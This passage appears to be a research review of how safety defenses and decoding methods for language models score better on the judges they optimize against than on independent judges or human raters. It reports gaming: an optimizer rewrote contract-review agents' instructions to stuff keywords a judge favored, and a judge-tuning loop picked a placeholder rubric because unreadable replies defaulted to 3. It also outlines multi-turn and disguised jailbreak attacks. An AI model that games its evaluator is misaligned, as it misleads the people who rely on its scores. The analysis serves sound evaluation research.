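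A method without a gradient might well leave almost no prompts flagged. If each new answer has a 30% chance of scoring below 0.1, ten draws would leave about 6 of Llama's 218 flagged prompts unresolved, and 90 draws would leave none. With a 5% chance, 90 draws would leave about two. These probabilities are hypothetical, but TSA's sensitivity tests also support this possibility. Llama's results barely depended on the number of noisy copies, and Saglam and Kalogerias note that even one copy can be enough. With one copy, the estimated gradient is just a random direction, which TSA follows if the copy scored lower and reverses if it scored higher.

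InferenceGuard provides more direct evidence, because Ji and colleagues gave simpler methods access to the same cost model. On Beaver, best-of-100 with the same safety budget raised the safety rate from 75.9% to 97.2%, close to InferenceGuard's 99.7% without its trained critic and 100% with it. Like the models in the TSA experiments, Beaver has had safety training. The gap was much larger on Alpaca, where best-of-500 reached 65.7%, while InferenceGuard with the critic reached 91.0% in about half the time. A more elaborate search can therefore be worth its complexity, at least for a model that rarely gives low-cost answers on its own.

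If best-of-n also got zero flags, access to the API would be enough to explain TSA's result. If TSA did better with the same number of calls, its gradient would be a more efficient way to find low scores. Testing whether TSA also reduced harm more would then require a judge that neither method had queried, because a more efficient search might be finding either refusals or the API's mistakes sooner.

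### What a second toxicity score changed

Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE has an advantage over its rivals because only TIDE can query Perspective, the service that scores the results. They call Perspective "the ground-truth oracle", although it is a classifier that makes mistakes. To check whether the gains hold on another measure, they re-scored the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. The TSA paper could have included a similar check with little extra work, since re-scoring requires no new text.

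TIDE and RAD both make text less fluent as they reduce its toxicity, so the paper compares TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model from the same family predicts the text, and lower values indicate greater fluency. Toxicity in the table is the score of the most toxic of three continuations, averaged over prompts. TIDE's lead is the percentage by which its toxicity is lower than RAD's.

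| Model | Perplexity, TIDE / RAD | Perspective, TIDE / RAD | Detoxify, TIDE / RAD | TIDE's lead, Perspective → Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.21 / 5.19 | 0.184 / 0.194 | 0.123 / 0.127 | 5% → 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.20 / 4.41 | 0.144 / 0.275 | 0.091 / 0.237 | 48% → 62% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 4.57 / 4.31 | 0.151 / 0.206 | 0.112 / 0.145 | 27% → 23% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.53 / 5.50 | 0.156 / 0.209 | 0.114 / 0.121 | 25% → 6% |

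TIDE still has lower toxicity on all four models, and Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that its gains transfer across scorers. The size of its lead, however, changes with the scorer. On GPT-2 Large, it falls from 0.053 on Perspective to 0.007 on Detoxify. The lead also shrinks on Llama and Gemma, though only slightly on Gemma in relative terms, and grows on Qwen3.

Undefended GPT-2 scores 0.591 on Perspective, and according to the paper, the undefended models have comparable scores on Detoxify. If GPT-2's Detoxify score is also 0.591, TIDE lowers toxicity by 0.435 on Perspective and 0.477 on Detoxify, while RAD lowers it by 0.382 and 0.470. The Detoxify results therefore give no sign that TIDE's improvement over the undefended model is inflated, but they do suggest that its advantage over RAD is overstated on Perspective.

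Perspective scores may favor TIDE because TIDE searched for low Perspective scores. Detoxify scores may also favor RAD, if RAD's reward model and Detoxify were trained on similar data and so make similar mistakes. Detoxify would then be biased between the two methods even though it is independent of TIDE's search. An overlap between Detoxify's training data and Perspective's would bias Detoxify scores toward TIDE and hide part of the overstatement in TIDE's Perspective results.

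The two scales also make it hard to measure how much the lead shrank. Both run from 0 to 1, but Perspective's scores are calibrated to be read as probabilities, and a difference of 0.05 may not mean the same thing on Detoxify. Percentages help only partly, because two classifiers could rank every text identically and still give different percentages if one spaced low scores more closely. A better comparison would count how often each classifier scores TIDE's continuation lower than RAD's for the same prompt, or choose a threshold for each classifier that matches human judgments equally well.

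The smallest leads, those on Detoxify for Llama and GPT-2, may also be due to chance. If the difference between the two methods on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 1,199 prompts has a standard error of about 0.006, which is about the size of those leads. The Detoxify results also omit the toxicity rate, the measure on which TIDE's Perspective lead was largest and depended most on the stopping rule.

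### Newer decoding defenses and their judges

Defenses that don't query the scoring judge while they run can still depend on it through their training. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to read a language model's internal state and estimate the probability that the finished answer will be safe. At each step, the defense draws several candidate tokens and accepts the first whose estimate exceeds a threshold. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provides the training labels and also judges the final answers.

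The guide's error on an answer then has two parts:

guide's estimate − truth = (guide's estimate − judge's verdict) + (judge's verdict − truth)

Scoring with Llama can catch text that the defense selected because the small network wrongly predicted Llama would approve it. It can't catch errors that the network learned from Llama. If Llama consistently approves a certain kind of harmful answer, the network learns to classify such answers as safe, and Llama approves them again in the evaluation. Using Llama as the judge is better than scoring the defense with its own guide, but Llama isn't independent in this report's sense because the researchers used it to build the guide.

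The share of answers that Llama judged harmless rose from 84% to 93.5% on the HH-RLHF dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails. A rival method called controlled decoding reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5% on the same datasets. Einbinder and colleagues gave all the rival steering methods the same small network, so this comparison isolates the effect of the decoding rule, which the TSA comparison does not. The rule still worked well when they added random noise to the network's estimates. On HH-RLHF, the harmless share stayed above 92% even with noise twice as large as the usual variation in the estimates. However, random noise mimics the first kind of error and doesn't change the errors that the network inherited from Llama.

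The method is also guaranteed to alter at most a chosen share of the answers that would have been safe anyway. The researchers calibrate this guarantee on held-out safe answers, so it depends on how accurately those answers were labeled as safe.

Chittepu and colleagues used judges that were more independent of the guide. They scored answers to 1,024 test prompts both with the Beaver models, which are closely related to the guide's training data, and with GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10.

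Whether the safety term appears to have any effect in best-of-n depends on which evaluation is used. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base model, the Beaver models rated the answers as highly harmful when λ, the weight on harm, was 0, and much safer at the calibrated value of 0.6. GPT-4o-mini rated harmlessness about the same at λ values of 0, 0.6 and 2.0.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini. Across all methods and settings, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. They argue that it combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgment of general quality, so its ratings barely change when safety improves at the expense of helpfulness. They therefore recommend the Beaver models for judging the tradeoff.

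This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini rated the outputs of all three token-by-token methods as more harmless at higher λ, so it can detect the effect of the safety term in some cases. The guide and the Beaver models may also share errors, and best-of-n may have selected answers that mainly models with those errors rate as safer. The correlation between the two ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because a judge can separate helpfulness from harmlessness and still be wrong about harm. Human labels for the answers selected at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 could show which judge is more accurate.

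## Experiments that add a second automated score

Re-scoring TIDE's texts with Detoxify took little extra work and changed the size of TIDE's lead. Human ratings of the same texts would have cost far more, so a second automated score is often the only check researchers can afford. This check is informative only if the second score is more accurate than the first, or at least has errors on different answers. The design of experiments with reward models guarantees this.

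### Proxy and gold reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the "gold" standard and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimized against a proxy and recorded the scores from both models. The gold model defines quality in this design, so any disagreement between the two is the proxy's error. As best-of-n sampling draws more answers, the proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score rises at first and then falls.

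Khalaf and colleagues used the same design to test their theory of where the gold score starts to fall. Their gold standard was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained small Pythia models as proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers ranked by AlpacaRM, and in half of the conditions they added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score peaked and then collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. When a proxy's scores conflict with the gold scores throughout their range, it is best not to use the proxy to select answers at all.

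To locate the peak, replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the model's ordinary answers, from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the average gold score at that percentile. The highest of n random percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected gold score of best-of-n is

G(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition for the peak:

∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

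The factor 1 + n·ln u is positive for percentiles u above e^(−1/n) and negative below it. Increasing n slightly therefore shifts probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it, and the gold score peaks when this shift no longer raises it.

A hypothetical case shows how early this can happen. Suppose the proxy ranks the lower 95% of answers perfectly, so that g(u) = u, but the gold score of the top 5% drops in a straight line from 0.95 to 0. The correlation between proxy percentile and gold score is 0.90, which most developers would be happy with. The integral works out to G(n) = 19·(1 − 0.95ⁿ)/(n + 1):

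| Draws (n) | Average proxy percentile | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The gold score peaks at six draws. From 31 draws on, picking an answer at random would do better.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a milder experiment of this kind. They had a language model write 60,000 answers to a single prompt and built a gold score that agreed with the proxy except among the answers the proxy scored highest, where the relationship was reversed. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a well-tuned method beat plain best-of-n by about 10% in gold score with roughly 50 or more draws.

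Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both scores and solves the peak condition numerically. It can choose n for best-of-n, or keep n fixed and soften the selection by picking each answer with probability proportional to exp(λ · proxy score). The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. Tuning λ let the method reach the peak gold score at large n without the collapse.

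A safety team could do the same with a slow, expensive judge as the gold model. But once the team has used that judge's verdicts to choose n or λ, the judge is no longer independent, and reporting its score as the result would bring back a weaker form of the original problem. The design also can't detect any of AlpacaRM's errors about human preferences, because AlpacaRM's scores are treated as the truth and its labels were used to train the proxies.

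### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

In the hypothetical case, the proxy failed because the best-scoring answers were bad. A judge can also select poorly because it barely distinguishes among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models of similar ability. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset's quality scores served as the reference.

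Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47. When Landesberg used the judge to pick one answer per prompt, its picks achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random picking that perfect picking would have achieved. The judge chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking.

Landesberg illustrates the problem with one prompt whose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer. A second, harder prompt could have answers worth 0.40, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. If the judge gives 0.8 to every answer to the first prompt and 0.3 to every answer to the second, the correlation between score and quality over the eight answers is 0.94. The judge still doesn't help choose an answer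 to either prompt, because its scores only distinguish the easier prompt from the harder one.

Each score is the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average. Selection within a prompt uses only the deviations, but the overall correlation uses both parts. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference. The correlation between the deviations was 0.27, so about seven-eighths of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from agreement between the judge and the reference about which prompts had higher average scores.

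The same data give a rough estimate of how much the judge's scores overstate gains in quality. The judge's deviations rise by 0.18 for each unit of true deviation. Dividing the squared correlation (0.27²) by this slope gives the slope in the other direction, about 0.4. If the relationship is roughly linear, each point of judge score gained by selection corresponds to about 0.4 points of reference quality. This assumes that a point means the same on both scales, which nobody calibrated against each other.

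Tied scores caused much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21%. However, that test included some very easy pairs. In a stricter comparison with four answers per prompt and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

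Adding easy cases also makes a judge look better than it is. When the pool included one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the four similar answers. Rescaling the scores to match the reference raised the overall correlation too, by about 23% on average across five judges, but the quality of the choices barely changed because the ranking stayed the same. For those five judges, the overall correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.87 and was always higher than the correlation within prompts.

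Landesberg studied answer quality, and the reference scores are only proxies for it. The result still makes a second safety score harder to interpret. If a second judge cannot tell apart answers to the same prompt, its scores will change little after selection, whether or not the selection worked. This may explain why GPT-4o-mini gave Chittepu and colleagues' best-of-n answers about the same harmlessness ratings at every weight on harm.

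### One defense trained on a judge, another on a rule

*ShallowDefend* directly compares a defense that learned from a judge with one that did not. The optimization happens during training, and the finished model does not query a judge when it answers. It may therefore have learned the judge's scoring tendencies, but it cannot search for a new judge error on each prompt.

The defense targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The model learns to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. Researchers trained one version with a reward from the HarmBench classifier, which marked the last reply of each conversation as safe or unsafe. They trained the other version with a rule-based reward. Each training conversation grew from a request already labeled harmful or harmless, and the model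 earned the reward if its decision matched that label and it then wrote a reply.

GPT-5-mini scored the answers for the main safety results, and five more judges re-scored the answers on five benchmarks. The paper describes all five judges as held out from training. That is true for the rule-based version, but the judge-trained version got its reward from the HarmBench classifier, which is one of the five, so only the other four were held out for that version.

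On Qwen3-8B, the rule-based version ranked first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and benchmark, while the judge-trained version fell outside the top two in 9. On MHJ, a set of human-written attacks, the judge-trained version ranked third or fourth under every judge, including the HarmBench classifier used to train it, so the rankings do not support the conclusion that it overfitted to that classifier. On Llama 3.1-8B, both versions stayed in the top two throughout.

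A better test compares how much the HarmBench classifier favors the version trained with it against how much other judges favor that version. For each judge, the table gives the average share of answers labeled safe, first as a gain over the undefended model and then as a difference between the two versions, in percentage points.

| Judge | Gain on Qwen3-8B, judge-trained | Gain on Qwen3-8B, rule-based | Judge-trained minus rule-based, Qwen3-8B | Judge-trained minus rule-based, Llama 3.1-8B |
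|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 44.1 | 46.7 | −2.5 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.5 | 47.3 | −5.8 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.6 | 43.1 | −4.5 | +3.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 36.3 | 40.6 | −4.3 | +3.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.9 | 30.6 | −1.7 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 34.4 | 42.2 | −7.9 | +0.7 |

The judge-trained version gains more under the HarmBench classifier, the judge used to train it, than under any other judge. But the rule-based version, which never used that classifier, gains even more under it, so the classifier mostly seems to register larger improvements whichever version it scores. Compared with the average of the other five judges, it favors the judge-trained version by about 2 points on Qwen3-8B and half a point on Llama, so if training taught the model this classifier's particular mistakes, the effect was small.

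All six harm judges could still miss an increase in needless refusals. On Qwen3-8B, the rate of needless refusals on the XSTest benchmark rose from 7% to 26% for the rule-based version and to 17% for the judge-trained one. On XSB, a similar test, it rose from 16% to 57% and 43%, respectively. Part of the safety gain therefore comes from refusing more requests in general, which another harm judge would not have revealed.

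### REINS under two more judges

Other defenses steer the model's internal activations and use no judge while it answers. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each harmful prompt, REINS finds the features that support the beginning of the undefended model's answer and sets them to zero. It also strengthens a fixed set of refusal-related features over the first few tokens.

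Ding and colleagues tested REINS on 300 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as planning a film's crowdfunding campaign. GPT-4o-mini labeled 90.3% of the model's answers harmful without REINS and 26.3% with it. Using the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro labeled 25.3% and 20.0% of the REINS answers harmful. Experts who did not know the judges' verdicts also reviewed every answer on which the three judges disagreed (16.8% of the total) and a tenth of the rest. Their review supported the conclusion that REINS works mainly by making the model refuse. Borderline answers typically either began with a refusal and then gave harmful details, or discussed the topic broadly without refusing or giving much practical help.

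The harmful rate therefore remains low with the new judges, but the size of the reduction is less certain because Ding and colleagues re-scored only the defended answers. In a separate comparison of nine undefended models on the same kind of prompt, Claude rated 54.7% of the answers harmful on average and DeepSeek 46.3%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o-mini. If the undefended rate in the REINS test fell in the same proportions, the reduction would be about 42 points under Claude and 37 under DeepSeek, compared with 64 under GPT-4o-mini.

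That is probably too pessimistic for this model. While building the benchmark, Ding and colleagues had a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, re-check the answers that GPT-4o-mini had labeled harmful. The two judges disagreed on only 26 cases, which people then settled. GPT-4o-mini had also helped select and revise the prompts, which could have tailored the benchmark to its errors, but the new judges were about equally lenient on three older benchmarks that GPT-4o-mini had not helped build.

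The refusal rate is the best-supported part of the result. GPT-4o-mini classified 3.7% of undefended answers and 63.7% of REINS answers as explicit refusals, and the two new judges classified 61.0% and 62.8% of the REINS answers that way. Refusals are easier to recognize than harmful answers, so judges with different standards for harm can still produce similar refusal rates.

Recording several kinds of outcome also exposed a weakness in a rival method, CorrSteer-A. It cut the rate of harmful answers to 43.7%, but 20.3% of its answers were empty, repetitive or incoherent, and these would have counted as successes under a harm score alone.

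### What a guardrail could read during the test

A reported benefit can be inflated even when the judge is sound. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found such inflation when they kept the judge fixed and changed what the defense could read. Nothing in their study optimized against the judge, so this problem is separate from a defense exploiting its own classifier.

In some systems, a guardrail screens requests before they reach a model. The guardrail can block a request, or the model can refuse it. Papers usually report the combined result and credit it to the guardrail. A blocked request never reaches the model and gets a fixed message, so an evaluator can easily separate the two kinds of refusal by counting exact copies of that message.

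The main test placed WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two models that accept text and images. The attacks disguised harmful requests as code to complete or as formal logic, with 100 prompts for each combination of model and disguise. The benchmark stores both the disguised prompt and the plain request behind it, so the evaluator had to choose which one to give the guardrail. A deployed guardrail would receive only the disguised prompt, because an attacker never sends the plain request.

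| What WildGuard read | Requests it blocked | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised prompt | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

WildGuard appeared to lower the attack success rate by 38 to 59 percentage points when its input was the plain request. The reduction was 9 to 20 points when its input was the text an attacker would actually send, so testing on plain requests overstated the benefit by a factor of roughly three to six.

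ECSO is a defense for models that accept images. It checks the model's first answer for harm, has the model describe the image in words, and then has it answer again from the description instead of the image. On the same two models, reading the plain request inflated ECSO's benefit by 12 to 36 points, compared with 24 to 47 for WildGuard. The largest gap was for ECSO on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the plain request made it appear to cut attack success by 63 points. With the disguised prompt, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

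Zhang and colleagues predicted that the plain, undisguised request would help ECSO mainly by improving its harm check. They tested this by supplying the plain request to one step at a time. Supplying it to the harm check made no significant difference. The effect came from supplying it to the final step, where the model answers again. This replaced the attack with a request that the model would refuse anyway.

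A third defense, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases the prompt several times and selects among the resulting answers. On one model, it cut the code disguise's success rate from 57% to 2 or 3% regardless of which text it received, because its protection came from the paraphrasing.

Zhang and colleagues also had three more judges from different companies re-score the answers, and every reported contrast kept its direction and statistical significance. A second judge would therefore have reproduced ECSO's inflated benefit. The answers in that test were less harmful, but they responded to a different prompt.

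It is unclear how widespread this mistake is. ECSO's released code builds every step from a single prompt field, so anyone who connects it to a benchmark can easily supply the wrong text without noticing. Zhang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in other released code but could not show that any other published result was inflated in this way.

### An agent that learned the judge's vocabulary

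*LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) describes the clearest case of a judge's score diverging from real performance. In runs spanning months, a language model rewrote the instructions of agents that review contracts and legal documents until the judge's score rose. The agents had to decide whether each contract clause broke a policy, quote the offending text and explain the problem. Simple rules scored the first two tasks, and a language model scored the explanation by comparing it with a human reviewer's.

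Because this judge weighted certain keywords heavily, the optimizer changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of them. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi, the agent's precision in finding problems did not change.

Wahi gives no figures for that precision, and the test sets of this kind had at most 19 cases. No set that small can yield both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates were probably calculated from different numbers of cases. The example is better evidence that the effect can occur than of its usual size. The optimizer also needed no query for each output, because it received scores only between rounds and wrote what it had learned into a fixed set of instructions.

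Results looked better on the largest test set, which had 100 cases. Optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement generalized. But the same kind of judge scored both groups, so learning phrasing that the judge favors would have raised both rates. The comparison therefore tests only whether the optimizer memorized the tuning cases.

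Another loop tuned the judge, which rated software from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the grading guide with a placeholder, and the scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies. The program silently recorded a 3 for each unreadable reply. Since most reference ratings were near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as its best version. Counting the unreadable replies would have revealed the failure.

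### What shrank, vanished or held

The results vary from full confirmation to no improvement at all:

| Experiment | First result | Second result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with trained proxies, Khalaf and colleagues | Proxy score rises with n | Gold score peaks and then falls in some runs | Shrank, then reversed |
| GPT-5 choosing among four answers, Landesberg | Overall correlation of 0.47 | 21% of the possible gain | Mostly vanished |
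| Judge-trained defense on Qwen3-8B, *ShallowDefend* | 44-point gain under the training judge | 29 to 42 points under five others | Held, somewhat smaller |
| Rule-based defense on Qwen3-8B, *ShallowDefend* | 47-point gain under GPT-5-mini | 31 to 47 points under five others | Held |
| REINS, Ding and colleagues | 26.3% harmful | 25.3% and 20.0% harmful | Low rate held, reduction not re-measured |
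| WildGuard, Zhang and colleagues | 38 to 59 points when it reads the plain request | 9 to 20 points when it reads the attack | Shrank |
| ECSO's largest effect, Zhang and colleagues | 63 points when it reads the plain request | 3 points when it reads the attack | Vanished |
| SemanticSmooth, Zhang and colleagues | Attack success falls from 57% to 3% | Falls from 57% to 2% | Held |
| Contract-review agent, Wahi | Judge score rises by 57 points | No change in precision | Vanished |

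These results cannot be averaged into a reliable rule of thumb, such as halving any gain measured by a defense's own classifier, because the fraction of the gain that remains depends on how hard the method optimizes and how strongly the two judges' errors are correlated. In the gold-score example, the same proxy produces a real gain at six draws and a real loss at fifty. The earlier formula for a second judge shows the effect of correlated errors.

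Differences between judges can also look like exploitation. *ShallowDefend* showed its smallest gains under Llama Guard 3, at 29 points compared with 44 under the HarmBench classifier. This is partly because Llama Guard 3 had already rated 97% of the undefended answers as safe on one of the five benchmarks, which left almost no room for improvement there. The rule-based defense shows the same ratio between the two scores, about two-thirds, even though it had no judge to exploit.

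Most of these experiments also do not closely match a defense that searches for a low score on every prompt. *ShallowDefend* used its judge only in training, REINS did not query a judge, and the guardrail study changed the defense's input. The proxy experiments select each output by its score, but they measure general answer quality against a standard that another model supplies. TIDE is the closest match among the safety methods because it searched for a low Perspective score on each text.

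## Human ratings of outputs chosen by an automatic score

A second classifier may repeat the first one's mistakes, so agreement between them can't settle whether a defense's outputs are safer. Human ratings are better evidence. Researchers in detoxification (trying to stop language models from writing insults, slurs and threats) and machine translation have collected many human ratings of outputs that an automatic score helped to produce.

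### Detoxified text under Perspective and under human raters

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three detoxification methods on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The first retrained the model on web text after removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The second was a test-time filter, which drew up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first one that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal state during generation to steer it toward text that a small classifier predicts to be non-toxic.

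Perspective also scored the results. To avoid filtering and scoring with the same classifier, Welbl and colleagues built the test-time filter on a different one, a BERT model. The separation was only partial, because the BERT model was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset from Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective.

The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

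| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Test-time filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

For the human study, the researchers took 300 continuations per setting, each up to 100 tokens long. High scores had become rare, so they oversampled high-scoring texts and reweighted the averages to compensate. At least three people from a pool of 49 labeled each continuation very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. Its human score was the share of toxic labels, excluding the unsure ones. Agreement among raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

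On average, the raters also found the texts less toxic after the interventions, and settings with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower human scores too. But among the texts that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap widened as the intervention became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives. The evidence is weakest for the most extreme setting, which combined all three methods and left only three samples in the highest score band.

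Much of this would happen even if the classifier's error rates never changed. Suppose it misses 20% of toxic texts and flags 2% of harmless ones, and a defense cuts the toxic share from 10% to 1%. Before the defense, the classifier flags 9.8% of texts, and 18% of those flags are false. Afterwards it flags 2.8%, and 71% of the flags are false. The flag rate has fallen by 72% and real toxicity by 90%, so the drop in flag rate understates the benefit. If a further method then stops the model from writing the harmless texts that trigger flags, the flag rate drops from 2.8% to 0.8%. This looks like another large improvement, but readers would find the output as toxic as before.

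Welbl and colleagues found signs that developers could easily end up doing this. Only 0.7% of the original model's continuations contained the word "gay", but 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5 did. After the strictest training filter, 30.2% of high-scoring continuations contained it. One of the researchers checked 50 such continuations and judged 32% of them false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. Lowering the score further would therefore partly mean writing less about gay people. The training filters had already had similar side effects. The original model predicted text about female and male actors about equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the text about women. The original model was already worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap.

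The classifier can also distort comparisons between groups. Even after the strictest filter, Perspective scores showed more toxicity for tweet prompts in African-American English (22% of prompts, compared with 14%). Human raters found no such difference, though with only 100 continuations per condition they could have missed a small one.

These false positives are a different problem from the false negatives that make a resampling defense look more effective than it is. The study has one result on a classifier that guided selection. For the unfiltered model, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.49 with Perspective and 0.59 with the BERT classifier. Under the test-time filter, which used BERT to select outputs, the correlation with Perspective fell to 0.35, but the correlation with BERT was 0.62. Apparently, BERT's scores were still informative about toxicity after being used to choose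 among four continuations. That is mildly reassuring for defenses that select lightly, but it is little evidence about a search with ninety queries.

### AURA's paired comparisons

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a simpler human test of a method called AURA. AURA measures how well each neuron outside the model's attention blocks separates toxic from non-toxic example sentences. It then permanently weakens the neurons that do this better than chance, in proportion to how well they do it. It does not query a classifier while the model generates text.

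A RoBERTa toxicity classifier evaluated the outputs automatically. The share of prompts for which it labeled at least one of 25 continuations toxic fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, depending on the model. The classifier was not fully independent of AURA, because its training data and AURA's example sentences both came from Jigsaw's comment datasets.

For the human test, seven models each continued 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts, once with AURA and once without. Five annotators from a pool of 108 compared each pair of continuations. On average, they rated the AURA version less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original less toxic in 14%, and saw no difference in the other 51%.

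Suau and colleagues summarize this result by saying the continuations were about half as toxic, but a ratio of preferences isn't a ratio of toxicity rates. If annotators distinguished only toxic from non-toxic text, pairs in which both or neither were toxic would count as ties. The 21-point gap would then equal the fall in the share of toxic continuations. Falls from 35% to 14% and from 80% to 59% would both fit these votes.

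The human margins broadly follow the automatic results across models. GPT2-XL had the smallest automatic reduction, a factor of 1.3, and the smallest human margin, 28% to 23%. Falcon-7B had a reduction by a factor of 2.1 and the largest human margin, 44% to 10%. The paper marks the toxicity result for every model as statistically significant, but the significance test checks only whether raters chose the three possible answers equally often. GPT2-XL's 5-point margin on 100 pairs could easily be due to chance.

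AURA also sometimes reduced coherence with the prompt, which a toxicity score does not measure. Annotators found the original continuation more coherent in 32% of comparisons and the AURA version more coherent in 14%. Coherence fell more often when AURA had reduced toxicity.

Both studies therefore suggest that large reductions in automatic toxicity scores are at least partly real. Neither tested a method like TIDE, which keeps changing the input until the result passes the same judge that is used to score it. Machine translation researchers have studied selection much closer to TIDE's.

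### Choosing among sampled translations

A translation model can default to greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. To get a better translation, developers often sample many candidates and use an automatic metric to select one. Quality-estimation (QE) reranking selects with a metric that predicts human quality ratings from the source text and the translation alone. This is best-of-n with a translation metric as the guiding model.

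Other metrics score a translation by comparing it with a reference, normally a human translation. No reference exists for a new text, so minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the samples as references for one another:

1. The system samples n candidate translations.
2. It takes one candidate and computes the metric's score for it against each of the n candidates, as if each were the reference.
3. It averages these scores, and repeats the process for every other candidate.
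4. It returns the candidate with the highest average.

If u(h, h′) is the metric's score for translation h with h′ as the reference, the rule is to pick the h that maximizes

(1/n) · Σⱼ u(h, hⱼ)

With 128 candidates, this takes 16,384 comparisons for one passage. Averaging protects against a single odd candidate but not against a mistake that many candidates share. Many of these metrics don't use the source text, so a candidate with a fluent but made-up claim can be chosen if that claim recurs across the samples.

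### Metric gains that raters did not see

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) applied both methods to translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro, sampling 128 per passage. The table shows some of their automatic scores, averaged over 14 language pairs. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are neural networks trained on human ratings, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

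| Decoding | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

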